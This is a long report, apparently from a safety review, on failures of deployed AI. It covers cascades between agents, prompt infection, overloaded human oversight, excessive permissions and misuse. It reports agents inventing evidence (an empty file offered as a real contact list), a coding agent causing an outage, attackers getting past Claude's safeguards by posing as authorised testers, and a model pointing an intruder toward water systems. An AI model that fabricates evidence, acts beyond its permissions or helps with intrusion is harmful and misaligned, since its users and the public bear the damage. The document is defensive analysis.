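A simplified model shows how programs that are harmless one at a time can have such an effect. Suppose that trading programs sell whenever a price falls, and that their selling lowers the price further. An initial fall of 1% leads to a second fall of k%, which leads to a third of k²%, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total fall is

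1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) per cent.

If each program adds 0.01 to k, a single program turns a 1% fall into a 1.01% fall, a difference its owner would hardly notice in a test. Fifty such programs turn it into a 2% fall, and ninety into a 10% fall. With a hundred, k reaches 1 and the fall continues until something else stops it, such as new buyers or a halt in trading. Real markets are more complicated, because programs differ and some traders buy when prices fall. But the model shows why adding a ninetieth program can do much more damage than adding the first, even if the two are identical.

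Reid and colleagues expect similar loops outside financial markets if many consumers let agents shop for them. For example, one energy supplier lowers its price slightly, and many agents switch their users to it on the same day. The supplier raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which does the same. Human customers also look for cheaper suppliers, but at different times, and many never bother, so demand shifts more gradually.

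Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Reid and colleagues suggest similar pauses for marketplaces where agents trade, along with mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction. Both measures would also slow down harmless trades.

### How instructions and errors spread

AI agents can also pass malicious instructions to one another through their output. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on in the same stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in the material. When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an attacker can write an instruction that also makes each affected agent pass it on. Researchers call this prompt infection.

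The instruction can travel in a message from one agent to another. It can also sit in a shared file or memory, where it may affect agents that start work weeks later. A public web page or a directory of software tools can carry it between unconnected organisations.

Whether an instruction spreads widely among AI agents depends on how many further agents each affected agent affects on average, the same quantity epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. Suppose an agent's output reaches 20 others and each has a 4% chance of adopting the instruction and passing it on. The average is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so one affected agent leads to an average total of about five, including itself, before the spread dies out. Connecting every agent to ten more raises the average to 30 × 0.04 = 1.2. The tenth round of transmission then affects about six agents and the thirtieth more than 200, and the spread continues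 until few unaffected agents remain.

The 4% chance of adoption is the same in both cases, and a developer could have measured it before release. Customers choose the number of connections, which determines whether the instruction dies out or keeps spreading.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) cites a benchmark in which an agent based on GPT-4 was vulnerable to planted instructions 24% to 47% of the time. If agents passed instructions on at the same rate, three to five connections per agent would be enough for the spread to grow. The true threshold is probably higher, because newer models may be more resistant than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and an agent that follows an instruction may not pass it on intact.

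Averages can also be misleading when agents are unevenly connected. If most agents write only to their own notes but one writes to a file that all the others read, the outcome depends mainly on whether the instruction reaches that agent.

Attackers have already tried to inject instructions into AI agents on public platforms. Reid and colleagues report that a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, counted 506 attempted injections in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from a single account. The count does not measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

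Errors can spread by the same routes without an attacker. In AI Village, a public experiment run by a non-profit organisation, models from several companies share a chat, a file system and other tools. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a non-existent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real.

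The four agents searched for the list over four days, each for more than eight hours, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents came from different companies, so a shared model cannot explain the error. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have made it much easier to dismiss.

Even when agents work in sequence, later ones often fail to correct the errors of earlier ones. Reid and colleagues describe a study of a system in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

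To reduce the spread of hidden instructions between agents, organisations can pass messages through an intermediate program that rephrases them, which tends to break up the instructions. They can label each piece of information with its origin and keep the label through every later step. They can also restrict agents to monitored channels, and limit what each agent may do so that a compromised one causes less harm.

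None of these measures has to be perfect to stop an outbreak. If rephrasing halved the chance of adoption in the example above, the average would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the spread would die out. But an attacker can look for wording that survives rephrasing, so a defence that keeps the average below 1 may later stop working.

### Who can act

A company that runs every agent in a system can shut them all down, but not if some of the agents belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues therefore divide deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

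| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | Help-desk or coding agents inside a company | The organisation, across the whole system |
| Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules | Agents that trade in an online marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents; the marketplace operator, or the parties to the agreement, for dealings between them |
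| Open environments: no common authority | Agents that deal with unknown agents on the public internet | Each organisation for its own agents; wider measures need voluntary cooperation |

In one example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which lasts several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the seller's agent had belonged to another department of the same company, a manager could have cancelled the order. Because the seller is a separate business, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

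The buyer could have prevented this by making its agent check its authority again before committing. The marketplace could also have helped by requiring a cooling-off period. Similarly, each of the booksellers in 2011 could have limited its own price, and Amazon, which ran the marketplace, could have flagged a textbook that cost over a million dollars.

A company can move to another tier without deciding to. It may build and test a customer-service agent on the assumption that customers are people. If a customer then uses an AI agent to make an enquiry, the company's system is dealing with software that the company neither chose nor controls. The company may not notice, because nothing on its own side has changed.

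In an open environment, an agent may not know who it is dealing with. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. In a Sybil attack, one person or agent uses many identities to give itself good reviews or fake a consensus. A reputation system that counts endorsements is therefore of little use until someone can establish how many separate parties gave them.

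Reid and colleagues offer organisations two ways to operate an agent among other AI systems. One is to give the agent a narrow task and few powers, and to treat everything it receives as potentially hostile. The other is to keep a more general agent and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The second option depends on infrastructure that is still immature. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, and nobody has clear authority to halt a failure that crosses several platforms.

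Their account of open environments is partly speculative, as they acknowledge, and nobody has yet observed agents taking control of such infrastructure at scale. One trend does point towards agents increasingly building their own environments. The report cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that, among servers offering tools to agents, the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

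### Why testers cannot try every combination

Testing agents together is an obvious response to these failures, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of kinds of agent. Twenty kinds can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,555 groups of two or more.

These numbers are manageable for pairs and groups of three. Under the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure are enough to put a group's failure rate below 1%. Running every group of three 300 times takes 342,000 runs, or about eight months on one machine if each run takes a minute. A thousand machines would finish in under six hours. Even the million larger groups would take those machines only about seven months.

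But many of these failures take longer than a minute to appear. The booksellers' programs completed one round a day, and the agents in AI Village searched for the missing list for four days. Testers can speed up a simple program, but each step of an agent based on a language model takes time and money. If each run took a day instead of a minute, the groups of three alone would occupy the thousand machines for almost a year.

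The count also allows only one agent of each kind. In the lake example, three identical boats were safe and four were not, so the number of copies matters. If copies are allowed, a tester could choose ten agents from 20 kinds in about 20 million ways. Testing small groups is also no substitute for testing large ones, since every pair and every group of three boats would have passed.

Updates also create untested pairs. If two of the 20 suppliers release new versions, 37 of the 190 pairs will include at least one of them. In a marketplace with hundreds of suppliers, at least one pair will nearly always be untested. In an open environment, testers cannot even list all the agents.

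Most combinations of agents will probably never occur or will be harmless, so testers can concentrate on those that seem likely or dangerous. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment and gradually adding more. They also recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as removing an agent or corrupting a message, to see whether the rest of the system contains the damage. When other organisations' agents are unavailable, a company can build stand-ins, though these may not behave like the real agents.

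Some protections don't require predicting what the other agents will do. A price ceiling would have stopped the booksellers' loop whatever rule the rival used. A total quota of 50 tonnes a month would keep the lake full however many boats fished it. Such limits are easiest to set where people already know which quantity must not grow too large. They protect less well against failures nobody has thought of, or against errors like the missing contact list, where no number passes a limit.

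### Evidence from laboratories and from the field

The best-documented cases outside the laboratory involve software simpler than language-model agents. The booksellers, the German petrol stations and the traders of 2010 all used programs that followed rules or optimised a narrow goal. These cases show that interaction failures happen in real markets and can be expensive, but not how often language-model agents will cause such failures.

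In AI Village and on Moltbook, language models act on shared systems outside a simulation. Both settings are unusual, since AI Village exists to observe agents and Moltbook is a social network built for them. They therefore provide little evidence about the rate of failure in ordinary deployments, such as an insurance company's claims department.

Most of the remaining numbers come from controlled experiments. In one that Reid and colleagues cite, adding a single persuasive adversary to a group of agents debating the answer to a question lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a version of the party game Werewolf, where players try to identify a hidden opponent, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. In an analysis of failures in multi-agent systems, about one in three were attributed to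 poor coordination, typically because agents withheld information or did not ask for clarification.

These results show that certain failures are possible and roughly how easily they occur under particular conditions. In the debate experiment, for instance, the researchers supplied the adversary, so the drop in accuracy measures how vulnerable a group is once an adversary has joined. A risk estimate would also need to include how often adversaries join.

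Standard safety tests so far provide little evidence about failures that arise when AI systems interact. Li and colleagues examined 40 agent safety benchmarks published between 2023 and 2026 and found that most of the testing takes place in closed, restricted environments. They argue that single-agent evaluations cannot predict how groups of agents behave.

The benchmarks give inconsistent results even for individual agents. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them and compared the resulting safety rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, no better than chance, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and values close to 0 mean no agreement. Some disagreement is reasonable because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but a good score on one does not show that a model is safe in general. None of the four was chosen to cover risks between agents.

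Few businesses have yet connected agents in ways that would expose them to these failures. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 often had several agents but rarely linked them deliberately. When they did, one agent usually handed the whole task to the next, with only one active at a time. The main exceptions were coding tools that divide work among several agents at once. Agents may also interact by accident when they edit the same document or calendar for different employees.

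The low number of reported failures is weak evidence that connected agents are safe. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about failures they catch internally, and public databases mostly record incidents that already attracted attention, such as a coding agent deleting a company's live database. A misunderstanding between two agents that wastes a few hours of work is unlikely to appear in these databases, even though records of many such cases would help researchers estimate how often larger failures might occur.

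## How an organisation's use of a model creates new failures

Most companies have not yet linked their AI agents to one another, but even a single system can fail because of how an organisation uses it. The organisation combines a tested model with its own data, staff and rules. Some additions are deliberate, such as a login that lets a coding agent change live systems, while others develop without anyone choosing them, such as a habit of approving whatever appears on the screen.

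### What the organisation adds

Each addition undermines a different assumption of the original test.

| Addition | What the test assumed | What can happen in use |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A mistake affects only a test environment | The same mistake changes or deletes live systems |
| Private data | Someone has chosen and checked the documents | The model relies on outdated or contradictory documents |
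| Procedures | A correct answer or a cautious pause is a good result | A later step turns the answer or the pause into harm |
| Staff who approve or override | A person has time to examine each request | Requests arrive too fast, or people stop checking |
| Suppliers | One party controls the model, settings and safeguards | Supplier and customer each change a part, and neither tests the combination |
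| Unrecorded uses | The organisation knows where it uses AI | Nobody assesses the use or thinks of it after a failure |

According to Amazon, one of several outages at its retail business in early 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have.

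The customer can tell more easily than the developer which of the customer's documents are out of date, as in the invented control-room case.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Safety researchers studied failures of this kind long before language models. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined disasters such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that systems are prone to such accidents when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways designers and operators do not expect. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene.

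Perrow thought that small failures in a system with both properties would eventually combine to cause a serious accident, even with good safety devices. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may still be rare.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen without any component failing. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they might. The software's requirements omitted this signal, so the software most likely treated it as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

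Leveson argues that safety depends on whether people and machines keep the whole system within safe limits. Reliability is a separate property, because a component can meet its specification every time and still do something dangerous.

Critics object that many supposedly normal accidents are ordinary management failures. Andrew Hopkins argued this in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), citing warnings from earlier incidents that had not led to action. The objection matters in practice because a company that ignored a plain warning could blame the complexity of its system.

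This objection applies less to Leveson's version because it counts managers as part of the system. But the theory is hard to refute if every accident shows that some control was inadequate. It is more useful for finding missing safeguards than for predicting which systems will fail.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, where Waymo operates hundreds of driverless taxis.

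A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

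In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that some traffic signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote staff for confirmation rose well above normal. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections for replies. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

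Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

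*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars in the city between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. Seven incidents involved public transport, including one that delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

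Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. This delay slowed the emergency procedure for removing a stranded car when the city needed it.

SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also believes its staff undercounted incidents because they were busy with the emergency.

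### How a queue overwhelms its staff

An invented example shows how a spike in requests can immobilise a fleet. Suppose 800 cars normally make a total of 100 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 200. The company appears to have twice the capacity it needs.

A power cut then raises demand to 1,600 requests an hour, or two for each car. The staff still answer 200, so the backlog begins to grow at

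1,600 − 200 = 1,400 requests an hour.

It can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer makes no new requests. If N cars are waiting, the other 800 − N make two requests an hour each. The backlog therefore grows at

2 × (800 − N) − 200 = 1,400 − 2N

cars an hour. Starting with no cars waiting, the number after t hours is

N = 700 × (1 − e⁻²ᵗ).

About 440 cars are waiting after half an hour, and about 600 after an hour. The number levels off at 700, because the 100 cars still moving then make 200 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can handle. A car that joins the queue at this point will wait three and a half hours.

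Partial remedies help little. Either doubling the staff or halving the requests from each moving car would reduce the final number of waiting cars only from 700 to 600. To avoid a lasting backlog with the original staff, the company would have to take 700 cars off the road or remove the need for most requests.

Even then, suspending the service doesn't immediately free cars that have already stopped. This may help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

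The real backlog was probably less severe than the invented one, since Waymo's cars recorded 1,593 stops over 11 hours and most drove on by themselves. But Waymo declined at the hearing to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders can't reconstruct the backlog.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That may be ample on a normal day, because the workers respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously. The ratio doesn't show whether there would be enough workers if hundreds of cars needed help within the same hour.

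Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell the fleet that a region has lost power. A Waymo manager says that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the main source of demand on remote staff, but also a human check that the company once considered worthwhile.

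The change addresses only one cause of blocked streets. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and remote workers treat every car as independent. Traffic trouble also returned on 4 July 2026, when the congestion had a different cause. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor contacted the state about Waymo cars that had made traffic worse that day.

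### Could a test have found it?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service earlier.

There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers, according to SFMTA, called the same hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. A large power cut is foreseeable in a city that prepares for earthquakes, although Waymo described the December conditions as a "novel challenge".

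Koopman's diagnosis is compatible with Leveson's view. A car that stops when uncertain may be safe on its own, and a remote check may make it safer. The danger came from applying both rules to hundreds of cars when a limited number of staff were available to do the checks.

A simulation of the fleet, the staff and a citywide outage could have revealed this failure, which a test with one car and one dark traffic signal could not have done. Waymo both developed and operated the system, so it had the information to run such a simulation. Fuller testing could therefore have caught the failure, although nobody could have predicted the exact evening it would happen.

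### People who stop checking

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. This safeguard is weaker than it looks because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking it oneself.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was highly reliable but occasionally wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who used it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

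Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

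The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 scans in the main set, a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a trained reader, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this effect.

Adding a second person does not necessarily prevent errors in using automation. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but not less likely to miss events. A separate experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that people made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall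 performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

### Approval steps that overload

Even a reviewer without automation bias can run out of time. Suppose an agent asks one person to approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day, and each takes four minutes to examine properly. The reviewer can examine 120 and has to approve or reject the other 280 without examining them properly. If two of the 400 are harmful, and the reviewer picks the 120 at random and approves the rest, an average of 1.4 harmful actions a day will go through, each logged as approved by a person.

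Refusing every action that nobody has reviewed would be safer, but it would stop most of the agent's work. Waiting for approval can also cause harm, as it did in the Waymo case, where the cars were standing in the road. When nobody has time to answer, an approval step can therefore fail either by allowing unreviewed actions or by delaying necessary ones.

Hospitals have long experience with the first kind of failure. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often the right decision. But frequent irrelevant warnings make it harder for clinicians to notice the important ones.

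An organisation can require approval only for actions that people cannot easily undo. If these made up a tenth of the invented agent's actions, the reviewer would have 40 to examine, which would take less than three hours. Someone still has to sort the actions correctly, because nobody would review a dangerous action misclassified as easy to undo.

### Agents with excessive permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were using its AI coding agent, Kiro, when a service used by customers went down for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times investigation based on accounts from four unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". A senior AWS employee called the company's AI-related outages small "but entirely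 foreseeable", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual work. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it.

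The accounts also differ on a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had been central to at least two disruptions. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but in a statement reported by The Decoder, it said only that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

Both explanations of the December outage can be correct. An agent can choose to make a harmful change, and its permissions determine how much damage that change can do. With narrower permissions, the same choice might have caused only an error message. Amazon's explanation therefore supports the view that an organisation can turn a tolerable mistake into an outage.

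Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require knowing how many changes people and agents each make, and how many of those go wrong. Even at the same error rate, agents could do more damage because they can make more changes. If one change in 10,000 is harmful, an engineer who makes five changes a day will on average make a harmful one every 2,000 working days, while an agent that makes 500 a day will make one every 20 days.

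After the outage, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. A second reviewer may catch mistakes, though the flight experiments suggest that two people can overlook the same one. Narrow permissions protect the system even if everyone overlooks a mistake, but they prevent the agent from doing some useful work.

The developer of a coding agent can measure how often the agent attempts something destructive in a copy of a live system, but can't know what access each customer will later grant it. Amazon was both developer and customer in this case, so it could have tested Kiro with the permissions its engineers had.

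### When supplier and operator share responsibility

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies a model and another operates it. The supplier may not see the customer's documents, permissions or staffing, and the customer may not know that the supplier has updated the model. After an accident, each may be able to show that its own part worked as specified.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, gives the example of an electricity-grid operator that uses a supplier's assistant. The assistant recommends an unsafe action, and a tired employee accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The response is delayed, partly because it is unclear whether the supplier or the grid operator is responsible. Meanwhile, other tools may reuse the incorrect information, and the effects may spread to other organisations.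 The scenario is hypothetical, so it shows a plausible sequence of events but not how common it is.

In San Francisco, a similar uncertainty arose between Waymo and public services over who should move disabled cars. According to SFCTA, city officials said that removing them was not the city's responsibility, and Waymo's representatives agreed that first responders should concentrate on emergencies. But during the power cut, emergency workers had moved some of the cars themselves because waiting for the company took too long.

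Rules for remote assistance might clarify such duties. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal regulation to ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophe (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). A later investigation by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found large differences between companies' practices.

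When a separate supplier provides an AI system, the contract can specify who monitors it, who must report changes and who may shut it down. The operator also needs to be able to shut it down in practice. For example, a contractual right to suspend an assistant is of little use at night if only the supplier's daytime staff know how to do it.

### Uses that nobody recorded

No contract covers a use that the organisation doesn't know about. Thapa and colleagues define "shadow AI" as unapproved or undocumented use of AI in an organisation's work, without formal risk assessment, security review, logging or oversight. In critical infrastructure, it may include asking a public chatbot to help diagnose a fault, write code or analyse an incident.

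Suppose an engineer at a water utility asks a chatbot to convert a page of pump settings to different units, then copies the result into a maintenance procedure. The chatbot's developer tested it for general use and never learns that the chatbot's answer affects a pump. The utility reviews the procedure as though an engineer had calculated every figure. If a wrong figure causes a failure, investigators may examine the pump, the sensors and the approved software before they consider the chatbot.

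The wrong figure may also remain in the procedure after the developer corrects the fault or withdraws the chatbot. A utility that had recorded its use of the chatbot could find the affected page and check it.

Undocumented use is hard to count. Many chatbots need only a web browser, so asking staff what they use may reveal more than inspecting software purchases. But employees who expect punishment have a reason to hide their use, so a ban may reduce what the organisation knows about the practice more than it reduces the practice itself. Employees have less reason to work around the rules if they have an approved tool and a simple way to record where its output goes.

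## Misuse that the developer did not foresee

Someone who misuses a model wants to do damage, unlike an employee who copies a chatbot's answer into a maintenance procedure, and will try something else when the first attempt fails. Developers test for misuse by checking how much a model would help the attackers listed in their threat model. But the list is finite and the test ends before release, while attackers can keep searching for new ways to misuse the model for as long as it is available.

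### Why attackers find what testers miss

An accidental failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses will keep occurring at about that rate if the uses stay the same. But once someone finds a way past a model's safeguards, that failure can become more frequent, because the person can use the method again and share it with others.

In a hypothetical example, one attempt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who make 5,000 attempts before release have a 61% chance of seeing every one fail. After release, 200 people who each make 100 attempts a day will together succeed about twice a day. If one of them publishes a method that works reliably, everyone who copies it will succeed nearly every time. Even if the testers accurately estimated the success rate of their own kinds of attempts, that rate will be too low for attackers who use the published method.

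Publication also helps the developer, who can read about the method and block it. But attackers can combine a model with tools its developer did not make, including hacking software and other companies' models, and then they may not need to get past its safeguards.

### Combining models that seem safe alone

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether attackers can combine models to do harm that no single model would do alone. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is obviously harmful. The most capable models can do the difficult part but refuse the harmful one. Weaker models with little safety training will often do the harmful part but cannot do the difficult one. An attacker who divides the task between them may get a result that neither would produce alone. The stronger model's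 safeguards never fail, because it receives only harmless-looking requests.

The main experiment's task was to write working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 tasks. They paired five openly available models with three versions of Claude 3, Anthropic's model family at the time, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Each model also attempted the tasks alone, once in a single step and once in parts. The attempts in parts show whether dividing the task would have been enough without a second model.

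| Weaker model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three Claude 3 versions, never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B rarely did, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Dividing the task without adding a second model made little difference or lowered the success rate. The benefit of a second model varied. Mixtral's success rate rose six percentage points with Opus and not at all with Haiku, the weakest version of Claude 3. Mistral 7B succeeded in about a quarter of the tasks by itself, so it was hardly safe even without a second model.

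The gain was smaller for 130 tasks that called for hacking scripts. Mixtral alone succeeded in 11% of them and Opus alone in 1.5%, while the pair succeeded in 22%. The researchers also tried to produce explicit images of people in unrealistic settings. Two image generators each succeeded in at most 2% of cases alone and in 30% together. The researchers judged these images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one, so this result does not depend on GPT-4's judgement.

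The code results depend on a language model's assessment of the outputs, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems. Hiring security experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a language model's help. The researchers also did not try hard to defeat the stronger models' safeguards directly, and they suspect that a better attempt would have worked for some tasks. The experiment therefore shows that combining models can help an attacker of limited skill, but it does not show that this is the attacker's best option.

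A developer can partly test for this kind of misuse before release. The weaker models were already available, so Anthropic could have tested the same pairs, but not pairs with models that other companies had yet to release. If three more suitable models appear each month, after a year there are 36 pairs that nobody could have tested at release. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers repeat such tests for as long as a model is in use.

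A developer who finds a dangerous pair of models still has to decide what to do about it. The stronger model contributed ordinary, secure code, which honest programmers request all the time, so refusing to write it would make the model much less useful. The paper adds that even a model that can only explain information well could help an attacker by summarising complicated material, such as a server's logs, for a weaker model.

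### An espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using a single capable model for espionage. It disclosed the campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002, in November and attributed it to a group that the Chinese state probably sponsored. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI agents carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations against about 30 targets around the world.

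People reportedly made only the strategic decisions, such as which organisations to attack and whether to remove data. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls this the first documented AI-orchestrated cyberattack, but adds that some researchers doubt it was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If an agent runs 900 routine scans and a person makes 100 decisions, the agent has carried out 90% of the operations, but the attack may depend mostly on the person's decisions.

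The attackers got past Claude's safeguards mainly by making it appear that Claude was working for a legitimate security company with permission to test its clients' defences. Security companies do this work every day, and a model that refused all of it would be of little use to them. The same request may be lawful or criminal depending on whether the network's owner has agreed. Those who test a model can check how easily it accepts a false claim of permission, but they cannot know which future customers will make one.

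By mid-2026, this kind of use was no longer a surprise. June testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a shift from typing requests into a chatbot to deploying agents that work autonomously. In one case, a group with suspected links to China used an agent against Asian technology companies. The agent could map a target and switch between tools without waiting for instructions.

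### The Monterrey water utility

In 2025 and 2026, another attacker used commercial models against several Mexican government bodies, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, analysed the campaign with Gambit Security. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises their findings.

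The unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to study the victims' networks, write tools, attack login credentials and move through the office systems. The tools included a 17,000-line program for use after a break-in, which the attacker refined almost in real time. In the utility's network, the scripts found a platform connected to the operational technology that runs physical equipment. Dragos reports that Claude independently identified this platform as a potentially critical target and looked for a route from the office network towards the water systems.

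The attempt to enter those systems failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised them. It also found that the models had sped up the use of already public methods for attacking industrial control systems but had not created any new ones.

This finding does not cover how a model can help an intruder find a target, which may matter more to a small utility. An intruder who knows nothing about water treatment might steal billing records and leave without noticing that one machine on the network connects to the pumps. A model that recognises the machine gives the intruder a new target as well as a faster way to attack it. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and the intruder in this case might have identified the platform anyway.

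### Scripts aimed at industrial controllers

In August 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of attacks on Siemens controllers that energy, water and agricultural businesses use. Their advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, calls the attacks "an active threat" and describes the attackers' use of "AI-assisted development". It says AI-generated scripts dramatically reduce the expertise and time attackers need to develop working tools.

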